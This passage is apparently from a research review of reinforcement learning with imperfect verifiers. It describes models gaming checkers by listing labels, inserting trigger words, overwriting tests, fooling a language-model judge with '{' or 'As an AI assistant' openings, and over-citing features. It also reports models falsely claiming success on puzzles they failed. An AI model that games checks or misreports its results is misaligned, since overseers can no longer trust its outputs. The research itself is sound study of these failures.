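*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, gives each train's direction, and asks for a short rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Many differently worded rules can be right, so the usual checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and tests whether it gives the correct directions. But simply listing the trains' directions ("train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east", and so on) also passes this check.

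To catch this, the researchers check each answer a second time on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name but the same colour, length and load. A real rule still works on the copy, but a list of names fails because the copy has no train 0. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. The method uses only the model's answer, so it works on closed commercial models.

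The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had gone through RLVR, produced shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which had not, produced none. Of the 498 shortcuts, 458 came from the harder ten of the twenty difficulty levels. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers put the list in the form of a rule ("a train goes east if it has this car, or this one, or this one"), which Helff and colleagues read as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. That may be reading too much into it, since the prompt asks for a rule and this is the easiest way to give a list that form.

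By themselves, these comparisons are weak evidence about training, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in much besides RLVR. Better evidence comes from two training runs that used the Olmo 3 recipe, started from identical base models and differed only in the checker. With the ordinary checker, a gap opened between the reward and the score on renamed puzzles, and it kept widening. Gupta and Joshi date its start to about step 250 and put it at 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. When the researchers used the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. So the ordinary checker did accept more wrong answers as training went on, but Gupta and Joshi class the outcome as a plateau, in which the true score stalls while the reward rises, rather than a decline.

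### Faults that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues ran arithmetic experiments with a checker that was exact except for faults they planted. When the checker accepted near misses, the true score plateaued. Two other faults each made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word, and the result depended heavily on the word. Gupta and Joshi give a final pass@1 of 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

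Adding the word also changed the rest of the answer. With "Certainly!", the models opened with the word and then did the sum properly. Once almost every answer began that way, almost every answer passed, and the models had nothing left to learn from. With "Python", the model wrote something that looked like code and then made up the output, because it couldn't run the code. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which is 79.637, one such answer gave about −33.05. Training therefore rewarded a habit that replaced correct arithmetic.

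Both faults applied to every problem and were easy to trigger, so neither fact explains the difference. The drop in pass@1 followed the product of two measurable quantities, which were how much better answers with the trigger did than answers without it and how often the model produced the trigger at the start. The model did not exploit a fault that worked only half the time. The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the damage, and total collapse occurred even where that rate began very low. A checker that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made strictly more mistakes, caused only a plateau. Presumably the one-sided checker rewards a model for aiming to that side.

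Rejecting correct answers did less harm. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and caught up later. The model learned to answer in Chinese when the checker rejected correct answers in English.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, studies a fault closer to those of coding agents, in which the model can overwrite the tests that mark its work. Gupta and Joshi report that the researchers first trained six models on example transcripts, 1.2% of which contained this hack. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, were hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all. When the researchers skipped the transcripts, two of eight models found the hack anyway, and their true reward levelled off. Where hacking became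 common, it peaked at 80 to 90% of sampled answers.

This result partly fits both accounts. The worst-affected models learned the hack from a small fraction of their earlier training data, and reinforcement learning then made it much more common. The result also shows that hacking depends heavily on the model, since most models that could have hacked did not.

Stopping a run too early can also give the false impression that a model has given up hacking. In an experiment by Wu and Tang that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model could overwrite its evaluator. Its early attempts to do so failed and it went back to solving the problems, but later it tried again and succeeded. Phi-4-mini ended with a hack rate of 99.9% and a pass@1 of 1.2%.

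### When the checker is a language model

Answer matchers for mathematics rarely accept wrong answers, which is the dangerous kind of mistake. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, found that over 99% of the answers accepted by three popular matchers were right. The matchers also rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because of how the model had written them. To recover these, the researchers had a small language model recheck every rejected answer. With this second check, Qwen2.5-7B reached an average of 58.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.1% with the matcher alone.

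They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better judge. On a fixed set of answers that the matcher had rejected, the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%. Training against this improved judge went well for about 450 iterations, and then the reward shot up. The researchers had GPT-4o mark answers to 1,000 training problems at each saved checkpoint, and its marks did not rise with the reward. Accuracy on the benchmarks then dropped and training collapsed. The policy had learned to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepted, such as a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish. The runs with the matcher alone and with the original small model did not break down in this way.

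Before the break, the run had been about as good as any of the others, with a best checkpoint averaging 58.1%. Testing the judge on ordinary answers would not have given any warning, because it had improved on those. It had become worse at handling answers that models give only after finding them by chance during training. Openings such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct" fooled it 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning.

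Whether a run collapses also depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment with a model as judge in which five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers.

### Checks that leave something out

Arunkumar and colleagues built a task in which a program can compute the true score of every sampled answer, which is rarely possible. An access-control policy allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role, and the model has to explain the decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the program can determine exactly which features mattered. The true score rewards citing those and no others. One of the flawed checkers tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so a model can always satisfy it by citing nearly every feature.

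After 150 steps with this checker, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.940 by the checker's measure on held-out cases, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The number of features it cited per answer had risen from about six to 7.5. A second run with the same checker ended at a true score of 0.639. Two runs with the exact score as the reward ended at 0.871 on average. The flawed checker therefore left the true score 0.218 lower on average than the exact reward did. Of that gap, 0.140 was improvement the model didn't make and 0.078 was decline from its starting score.

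When the researchers repeated the experiment in different software, with two models and several other changes, the model trained on the flawed checker did worse than its counterpart in all ten runs, clearly in seven. But the shortfall was between 0.017 and 0.096, and none of the explanations they had registered beforehand accounted for the difference. One prediction did hold. Better preparation before reinforcement learning increased Phi-3.5-mini's shortfall from 0.017 to 0.087, so a more capable model was harmed more by the same flaw.

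Several other flawed checkers did little or no harm in the original experiment. One used an outdated policy with a rule missing. Its scores were far too low, but it still ranked good explanations above bad ones, and GRPO-style training uses only score differences within a group.

One widely used reward trains models to obey constraints that a program can test, such as "include exactly five numbers", but ignores whether the response answers the question. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, quote a reply from DeepSeek V4 Pro that passes the check in full: "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". Three language models rated its quality at an average of 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for DeepSeek's unconstrained answer.

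The researchers then trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on this kind of check, in five configurations. On IFBench, a benchmark of such constraints, the average share of prompts with all constraints met rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Ratings also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had met the constraints before training, so the difficulty of obeying them does not fully explain the loss of quality. Qwen3-1.7B's answers shrank from 485 tokens to 152. A modified reward that also depended on how natural the response would be as an answer to the question alone raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64%, with quality at 4.59, so the two can improve together.

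Here the models did end up worse than they began, without a planted fault or a rare exploit. The evidence is limited because comparing the models before and after training does not show when the decline began, and because the quality ratings came from a language model. But separate benchmarks with detailed marking criteria support the result, as the trained models beat their starting points in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

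### A preregistered trial with leaky tests

Test suites for code have a different fault. They accept particular wrong programs on particular problems, and there may be no general trick for a model to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how such faults affect training, and set the main question and the criteria for answering it before collecting the results.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 problems from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises with about three tests each. Five runs used these original tests as the reward, and five used the extra tests from MBPP+, an extension that adds roughly 105 per exercise. The two sets of runs were otherwise identical, with the same exercises and random seeds, 400 steps and no KL penalty. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both sets of models on 292 held-out problems.

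The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the other group. On the held-out problems they scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. Zhang had decided in advance to treat any loss below 1.5 points as acceptable, and the largest loss in the interval is about half that. Both groups improved on the starting model by two or three points on held-out MBPP problems, so their scores were not similar simply because neither had learned.

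Nearly all of the extra reward came from incorrect programs that the original tests accepted. Over the whole run, those tests accepted 58.8% of sampled programs. 50.0% passed both sets of tests, and 8.8% passed only the original ones. In the other arm, 50.4% passed the extra tests. So p was 0.588, q was about 0.15, and p(1 − q) was about 0.50, almost exactly the pass rate in the other arm.

A correct program can fail the extra tests, because some of those tests are faulty. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 accepted errors and confirmed that 1,342 (47.57%) were wrong code. The others failed for reasons such as a defective test, an input that the exercise did not require programs to handle, or a timeout. Zhang labels the 47.57% figure exploratory. Its interval is wide (36.4% to 60.5%) because the errors cluster on a few exercises, and the figure was 68.84% under the first version of the audit's rules.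 If it is accurate, only about 7% of the rewarded programs were wrong, so the lack of damage is not surprising.

The strongest evidence for the inheritance account is that q did not grow. It averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. The errors also seem to predate training. Zhang took 16 samples per exercise from the untrained model and recorded which exercises had leaks. This record predicted where accepted errors would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A further check looked at 11 recurrent errors across three untrained models. In nine of the 11 cases, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted errors as it was after training. Training also did not converge on a single wrong program, as all 55 confirmed errors from the most prolific source were different.

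Training could have amplified the checker's errors. In 11.9% of the groups that contained any accepted program, every accepted program was wrong, so the update favoured only wrong code. This had no visible effect on q over 400 steps.

Two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, gave similar results, with 45.37% and 62.78% of accepted errors confirmed as wrong. The accepted-error share was flat in the Llama model and fell slightly in the DeepSeek one. Zhang then ran both for 800 steps and again found no growth in that share. This result is informative for the DeepSeek model, because the experiment could have detected a rise of 0.43 points per hundred steps. It is much less informative for the Llama model, because the experiment would have missed a total rise of four points about 63% of the time.

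Zhang checked whether the average hid damage on particular exercises. On the 47 held-out exercises with known leaks, the Qwen model trained on the original tests did 1.60 points worse than its counterpart, but the DeepSeek model did 1.39 points better than its own. These results don't settle whether training on the original tests hurts performance on such exercises.

### What random noise adds

People often cite *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), a study of random noise, in support of the same view as Zhang's trial. The study trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and reversed the test results for a randomly chosen fraction of groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training was within one point of the clean result of 0.890, and at 30% it was two points lower. The intervals are wider than these differences. At 20%, the interval runs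 from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The arithmetic of GRPO explains much of this tolerance. Reversing every verdict in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens to a fraction f of groups, the average advantage is

(1 − f)A + f(−A) = (1 − 2f)A.

When 20% of groups are reversed (f = 0.2), the update keeps its direction and 60% of its strength. Reversing individual answers is worse because it scrambles the ranking within a group. With 10% reversed, the best score was 0.864 for individual answers and 0.891 for whole groups, compared with 0.900 without noise, though some of these figures come from only two runs.

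Plesner and colleagues generated new noise each time a problem came up, and they state that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots. Their result is therefore not evidence about whether errors the checker accepts become more common during training.

Their results suggest caution in blaming late declines on checker errors. With the supplied tests and no noise, Llama 3.1 8B's score peaked at 0.658 after about 60 steps and finished at 0.505. Training and scoring used the same tests, so wrong programs that passed them cannot explain the drop.

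### Scale, horizon and the kind of error

Zhang's negative result comes from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short programs and few samples. By the published counts, each 400-step run sampled 6,400 answers, about as many as *DeepSeek-R1* sampled in 13 steps. The 800-step runs reused the same 250 exercises. In Huang's experiment the trouble began at around iteration 450, and in Helff's at around step 250, with larger models and probably many more samples per step. There is also some reason to expect stronger models to find more of a checker's faults, given GPT-5-mini's shortcuts at high effort and the harm to the better-prepared Phi model.

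The evidence for amplification is also limited. Much of it comes from experiments with deliberately planted faults and from experiments that each use only one kind of puzzle. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that involve training a model and examine checker errors, and 44 of them use a Qwen model.

Still, model size and training length cannot be the whole explanation. Moya and colleagues' hint-copying model was smaller than Zhang's and collapsed after far fewer samples. It could pass on every prompt by copying the hint, whereas Zhang's models made unrelated mistakes that each passed on one exercise.

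### How many prompts accept the same wrong answer

Li and colleagues tested whether this difference matters, using the multiplication task from the previous section. The task has 64 prompts, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and 100 possible answers, from 00 to 99. The network has only about 100,000 parameters, so the researchers can compute the probability of every answer to every prompt. As before, the checker accepts the right answer and one wrong answer to each prompt. At one extreme, each prompt has its own accepted wrong answer. At the other, all 64 prompts share the same one, say 47. The checker's error rate stays the same, and only how widely the wrong answers are shared changes.

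Before reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy was 44.1% and q averaged 0.128. After training with a separate wrong answer for each prompt, accuracy was 97.4% and q had fallen to 0.025. With one wrong answer shared by all the prompts, accuracy was 84.0% and q was 0.160. More sharing meant more accepted errors at the end of training, although the rise from 0.128 to 0.160 is within the margin of error. The ten runs with a single shared wrong answer ended with q between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median of 0.11 was below the starting value.

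The mechanism follows from the way training compares rewards with an average. Suppose that the acceptance rate p is the same on every prompt, and let u be the fraction of prompts that accept the answer 47. Where the checker accepts 47, its reward exceeds the average by 1 − p. Where the checker rejects it, its reward falls short by p. If the model gives 47 equally often everywhere, and all the prompts act equally on the shared weights, the net push on it is proportional to

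u(1 − p) − (1 − u)p = u − p.

With p at 0.5, an answer accepted on a quarter of prompts gets a push of −0.25, and one accepted on all prompts gets +0.5. Rejections on other prompts therefore help suppress a mistake that passes on only a few. As p rises, a mistake must be accepted on more prompts to keep spreading, so it may spread early in training and die out later. This is a simplification, and Li and colleagues warn that it does not predict where suppression changes to growth. In particular, a model seldom makes a mistake equally often on every prompt. If it gives 47 mainly on prompts where that answer is accepted, the other prompts do little to discourage it.

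To confirm that shared weights were responsible, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the network. The effect of sharing the wrong answer disappeared. Even when the checker accepted the same wrong answer for every prompt, q fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 0.959.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, determines how large the effect is. The table gives the change in q from its starting value.

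| Training method | Each prompt has its own wrong answer | All prompts share one |
|---|---|---|
| Adam (a standard optimiser), smallest learning rate that reaches nearly the best reward | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO with eight sampled answers | −0.103 | +0.663 |
| Plain gradient descent | about −0.08 | about +0.87 |

This difference doesn't show in the reward, because the two Adam settings reach practically the same reward when all the prompts share a wrong answer. At higher learning rates, from 0.01 up, even the separate wrong answers spread in all ten runs, and accuracy at 0.01 fell to 0.275. So the checker and the task alone don't determine the direction of change. But at every learning rate where training converged, accepted errors increased as more prompts shared a wrong answer.

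The choice of which fault to repair can make a large difference to accuracy. Li and colleagues built a checker with one shared fault and several separate ones, then tried two repairs that eliminated the same number of wrongly accepted answers. Accuracy was 0.987 after removing the shared fault and 0.909 after removing the separate ones. At the higher learning rate of 0.003, the gap between the repairs was 38 percentage points.

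Li and colleagues suggest this may be why earlier studies disagree. Overwriting the tests works on every problem in *Countdown-Code*, while each leak in MBPP helps with only one exercise. Several other cases seem to fit. A "{" could fool Huang's judge whatever the question, and citing every feature works for any access decision. Listing labels also works on every train puzzle, but the text of the list changes each time. The multiplication experiment covers only wrong answers that are identical character for character, so it doesn't cover this case.

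The fit is not perfect. "Certainly" passed on every problem but did not destroy the model's arithmetic, so it also matters whether the rewarded habit interferes with correct work. Most of the models in *Countdown-Code* never adopted a hack that was always available. The multiplication results suggest that errors specific to one prompt should become rarer, but Zhang found that they held steady in two of three models. Nobody has estimated u for any of these language-model experiments, though Li and colleagues propose starting with the training samples that Zhang released.

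## Does further training make a model more fragile when its inputs change?

The checkers in the last section accepted wrong answers. Even a verifier that never does this scores only the final answer, and only on prompts worded like the training prompts. Its reward does not depend on how the model responds to misleading text, whether its written reasoning supports its answer, whether it reports being stuck, or whether it refuses to help with a crime. Training can change all of these while accuracy improves, making some better and others worse.

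### Misleading captions and false starts

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and tested checkpoints from throughout the run. They used simple questions about counting and position, such as how many chairs a picture shows. They tried to mislead the model by either putting a false caption before the question ("This is an image with five chairs") or writing a false first step into the model's reasoning and letting it continue.

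The starting model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, with 7 billion parameters. Training used GRPO with eight answers per question and no KL penalty. An answer earned 0.1 for following the required format and 1 if it was also correct. The researchers compared three mixtures of training data:

- about 32,000 questions on spatial relations and 15,000 on counting
- the same questions plus 2,100 geometry problems
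- all of these, with extra text added to 40% of the spatial and counting questions

The extra text was a caption or a first reasoning step, true half the time and false the other half. If it had always been false, the model could have learned to reject every caption without using the picture.

During training, accuracy rose on both unmodified and misleading questions, so by this measure further training did not make the model more fragile. But models trained without the extra text still lost a lot of accuracy when a caption was false. Models trained with it were almost as accurate with false captions as on unmodified questions. False first steps still reduced their accuracy more than false captions did, even though the models had trained on both. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models strongly tend to continue any reasoning that has already begun, but can treat a caption as optional.

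The content of the captions affects accuracy. When the researchers gave existing models the caption "This is an image.", their accuracy hardly changed, but true captions raised it.

### Right answers with the wrong reasoning

Zhao and colleagues also had another language model, Qwen3-32B, judge whether the conclusion of the model's reasoning matched its final answer. In one response, a model reasons that a room has one curtain and then picks the option for two, which is the correct answer. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives this response full marks. Two other judge models agreed with Qwen3-32B on 89 to 94% of responses. The test doesn't show whether the reasoning produced the answer, because it only compares the two pieces of text.

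During training, the share of responses that were both correct and consistent generally fell, even on unmodified questions. This can happen while accuracy rises. In a hypothetical case, if accuracy rose from 60% to 70% while the share of correct answers with contradictory reasoning rose from 5% to 25%, the share of responses that were both correct and consistent would fall from 57% to 52.5%. Adding captions and first steps to the training data did not stop the decline.

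GRPO reinforces every token of a correct response, including reasoning that contradicts the answer. This matters because the model often doesn't need sound reasoning to get the answer right on these tasks. Zhao and colleagues took five models that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model and made them skip the reasoning. On four of the five benchmarks, no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.3 percentage points. On the fifth, whose questions take several steps, two models improved by 5 to 6 points.

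Among the five existing models, those that kept the most accuracy after a false first step had the least consistent reasoning. This is partly a result of the test. A model given a false start can follow it to a wrong answer, which counts as consistent, or silently drop it and answer correctly, which counts as inconsistent. It can also correct the error explicitly, but the open models did this only occasionally. This explanation does not apply to the decline on unmodified questions, which contained no planted false start.

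Another test compared the original Qwen model with models trained further from it by asking them to draw a box around an object in a picture. A caption that put the object on the wrong side of the picture reduced the overlap with the correct box by 6% for the original model, and by 6%, 13%, 39% and 52% for four of the further-trained models. So some training recipes made the model much easier to mislead, while one made no difference. Some of these recipes included supervised training on worked examples, so reinforcement learning may not have caused all of the damage.

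Zhao and colleagues also found that results varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between data mixtures. Comparisons between mixtures are therefore less reliable than the trends that all three share.

### A reward for consistency

To keep reasoning consistent with answers, Zhao and colleagues changed the reward so that a correct answer counted only if Qwen3 judged that the reasoning agreed with it. Without the extra captions and first steps, the reasoning stayed consistent with the answers, and accuracy on unmodified questions generally improved.

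When Zhao and colleagues combined the new reward with the extra text, training became unstable and often collapsed. One picture showed carrot sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, with a caption that called them celery. The model trained on the extra text alone gave its own description of the scene and answered correctly. The model trained with both the reward and the text copied the caption into its reasoning and answered "celery sticks". If the caption had been true, this response would have earned the full reward for being correct and consistent. Half of the extra text in training was true, so copying was often rewarded. Zhao and colleagues describe these runs as early attempts, so a better combination may exist.

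They also tested four closed models (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview). These lost less accuracy to misleading text, and their reasoning agreed with their answers more often, so training a model to reason doesn't inevitably make its reasoning contradictory. But it's unclear what the companies did differently, because they don't publish enough about their training. The test was also different. The researchers couldn't write a false step into a closed model's reasoning, so they told the model in the prompt to start from that step.

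Some of the remaining errors are open to interpretation. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified four bananas in a picture captioned as containing none, but it treated the caption as a premise of the puzzle and answered zero.

### Gains that depend on the wording

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, reworded the instructions without changing the task, which is a milder change than adding misinformation through a false caption. They trained two vision-language models with GRPO on school examinations, medical images and documents, then tested them with up to 15 instruction templates. The table, which includes their own method, PIRL, gives plain averages of the models' scores on seven benchmarks, each the mean of three runs.

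| Model | Training | Original template | Reworded templates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 49.9 | 49.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 52.2 | 49.2 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO, five templates | 51.5 | 50.4 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PIRL | 52.8 | 52.7 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 55.4 | 55.8 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GRPO | 57.5 | 56.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GRPO, five templates | 57.0 | 56.1 | −0.9 |
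| Qwen3-VL-8B | PIRL | 58.4 | 57.8 | −0.5 |

Plain GRPO improved the older model by 2.3 points on the original template, but the gain disappeared when the prompts were reworded, and the trained model did worse than the untrained one on five of the seven benchmarks. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, its score dropped from 48.1 to 41.4, below the untrained model's 42.4. The newer model kept about half a point of its 2.1-point gain after rewording.

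Three of the seven benchmarks were outside the training distribution. Even on the original template, GRPO lowered the older model's score on two of them, from 8.5 to 7.5 on Olympiad physics and from 44.8 to 42.1 on a broad medical test. It raised the newer model's score on all three. The losses on unfamiliar tasks are small and depend on the model, but both models are sensitive to wording.

Tang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that training doesn't favour one model over another if they differ only on prompts it never uses. Suppose every training prompt asks for the answer in a box. A model that always uses a box earns the same reward as one that follows whatever format the prompt requests. If a fifth of users' prompts ask for a different format, and the checker enforces it, the model that always uses a box scores 20 points lower in use, even if both models get every answer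 right.

The second explanation is that the usual reward is 1 only if the answer is correct and in the right format, so a zero doesn't show which was wrong. Let c be the probability that an answer is correct and f the probability that its format is right, and assume the two are independent. The share of the reward's variance that reflects correctness, given the format, is

(1 − c) / (1 − fc).

With c at 0.5, this share is 0.91 when 90% of answers have the right format, but only 0.56 when 20% do. This effect applies mainly to a model that hasn't yet learned the format, so the first explanation seems better for a late decline. The calculation also suggests that some lost points may be correct answers in the wrong place rather than failures of understanding.

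PIRL changes training in three ways. It varies the instruction's wording among five templates. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a format failure, plus a small bonus based on meaning. It also trains the model against an adversary, which at each step shifts the instruction's numerical representation, within a fixed distance, in the direction that most reduces the reward. The model then trains on the shifted version, with a penalty if its token probabilities differ from those for the original.

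The full method nearly eliminated the drop, but most of the benefit may come from the five templates and the new reward rather than the adversary. On the three examination benchmarks, rewording lowered plain GRPO's score by 2.3 points. With the templates and the new reward but no adversary, the change was 0.0. Adding the adversary made it +0.6, but Tang and colleagues treat differences of up to 1.5 points as inconclusive.

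### Drops that come from the benchmark

Tang and colleagues also ran a harsher test that altered the questions. Plain GRPO raised the older model's score on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, from 64.7 to 73.5, but on the altered version the trained model scored 61.4 and the untrained one 66.1. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, the alteration lowered the trained model's score from 70.1 to 21.6 and the untrained model's from 68.4 to 21.4. Both fell because the alteration had turned multiple-choice questions into open ones, which are harder. A drop in the trained model's score is therefore evidence about training only when the untrained model has taken the same test.

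The original score can also be too high. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 80% of a problem's text and asked them to complete the text and solve the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 58.0% of the answers right on MATH-500, an older benchmark, and none on the 2025 AIME. A small Llama model got 2.8% right on MATH-500 and none on the AIME. Tu and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models had probably already seen many of the older problems, though AIME problems are also much harder, so the accuracy figures alone don't prove this. A Qwen model that does well on MATH-500 and badly on new problems may therefore have memorised the old ones during pretraining, before any reinforcement learning.

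Tu and colleagues also retested published RLVR models under a common procedure, averaging 32 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, Open-RS3-1.5B scored 30.9%, compared with the 46.7% its developers had reported, and STILL-3-1.5B scored 31.5% instead of 39.3%. A few scores were higher than reported, including one Nvidia model's 85.7% on another competition, up from 79.3%. Some of the reported figures came from different sampling methods, so the gaps are not all due to error or luck.

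On the AIME, the random seed and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points. The competition has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points. A single test of this size could not detect most of the effects in the table above.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

Under a reward of 1 or 0, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average, so guessing always has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know". In GRPO, if a group of eight responses contains one correct guess and seven "I don't know" answers, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38.

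Song and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "hallucination tax" for this kind of cost. Tu and colleagues cite this work as finding that refusals often drop sharply after RLVR, with models answering questions they would previously have declined. Tu and colleagues also compared three groups of models on factual questions. "Shared accuracy" covers only questions that all the models in a group attempted. To calculate calibration error, evaluators sort answers by the model's confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

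| Model | Questions not attempted | Shared accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, trained on worked reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, trained on worked reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
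| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The reasoning models attempt far more questions. In the two Qwen groups, they are no more accurate on the questions that all the models attempted, so the main change is that they are more willing to answer. These figures are poor evidence against reinforcement learning, because models trained only to imitate worked reasoning already attempted nearly every question. The models with reinforcement learning attempted about as many and were slightly better calibrated. Training examples that always end in an answer may teach a model to always give one. DeepSeek-R1 also became better calibrated than its predecessor, although its training included supervised stages.

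Tu and colleagues describe the tax as neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR, and their data support this. But a reward of 1 or 0 still gives a model no reason to abstain. How much harm this does presumably depends on how often the model still abstains when reinforcement learning begins. The 14B and 32B models trained on worked reasoning already abstained so rarely by then that further training could not reduce it much.

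### Whether a model admits failure

A model can also fail at a problem and then either admit it or claim success. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target. The researchers first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to report failure, using 865 correct solutions and 135 examples of honest failure. They then trained it with a form of GRPO for 300 steps, with 32 sampled answers per step and no KL penalty. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle.

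One response from the trained models only appears to verify its result. It includes the steps "18 - 5 = 13, 13 - 3 = 10. Yes!", but its final expression is 18 − 5 − 3 + 5, which equals 15 and uses the 5 twice.

The researchers repeated the whole training run 20 times with different random seeds. By the end of training, the model solved the puzzle in 34% to 49% of test answers and admitted 26% to 90% of its failures, depending on the seed. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of the solve rate. In another model family, OLMo, the admission rate ranged from 7% to 90%.

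Reinforcement learning made the model's rate of admitting failure unpredictable rather than steadily lower. The model admitted 67.7% of its failures before training and 62.8% on average afterwards, with ten runs ending above the starting rate and ten below. The test used puzzles on which the starting model had failed and said so, which probably favours the starting model a little.

There was some reason to expect admissions of failure to decline. A model admits failure only in failed attempts, so when a group also contains a success, GRPO lowers the probability of the admission along with the rest of the failed attempt. Feng and colleagues examined 517 such groups, and the update worked against the admission in every one. Shielding the admission's tokens from the update raised the rate of admission by 19 percentage points in a pilot with three pairs of runs. But removing the penalty on failures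 did not eliminate the differences between runs, so this mechanism can't be their main cause.

Very small disturbances are enough to make runs end with different results. With the same seed and data, the researchers changed only how they split each batch for processing. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference to the update, but computers round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. Across six ways of splitting the batch, admission ended between 19% and 85%. Repeating a run with identical settings gave an identical result all five times.

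Runs can also diverge late. Feng and colleagues started ten continuations from a complete copy of one run at step 150, differing only in the random sampling of answers. By step 300, the rate at which the models admitted their mistakes ranged from 11% to 88%, the widest spread in eight such tests. The median standard deviation across the tests was 10 percentage points, so most mid-run states were less volatile. Still, a model that admits its mistakes at step 150 may no longer do so by the end of training.

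The cause seems to be that the reward does nothing to maintain the behaviour. To test this, the researchers taught a model to say "Thanks for the question." in some of its answers, with no rule for when. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing the phrase ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should say it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at step 300.

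A KL penalty can keep a model's rate of admitting failure stable without a reward for honesty. Feng and colleagues applied one only to failed answers in the correct format. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 18.9 to 8.9 percentage points, but the model solved fewer puzzles. Part of the fall came from slower learning, since the standard deviation without the penalty was 13.9 points when the researchers compared checkpoints that solved equally many puzzles. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation fell from 28 to 9 points over 19 pairs of runs, and the model solved 6.9 percentage points more puzzles. False claims of success dropped from 27% of failures to 14%.

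The penalty preserves whatever the starting model does, so it helps only if the starting model is honest. The instability is not universal, since smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models did not find the same large spread. But the instability, together with the variation between seeds in Zhao's experiment, makes single runs hard to trust. If a team trains one model with each of two rewards and finds that one model is more honest, the difference may be due to chance.

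### Refusing harmful requests

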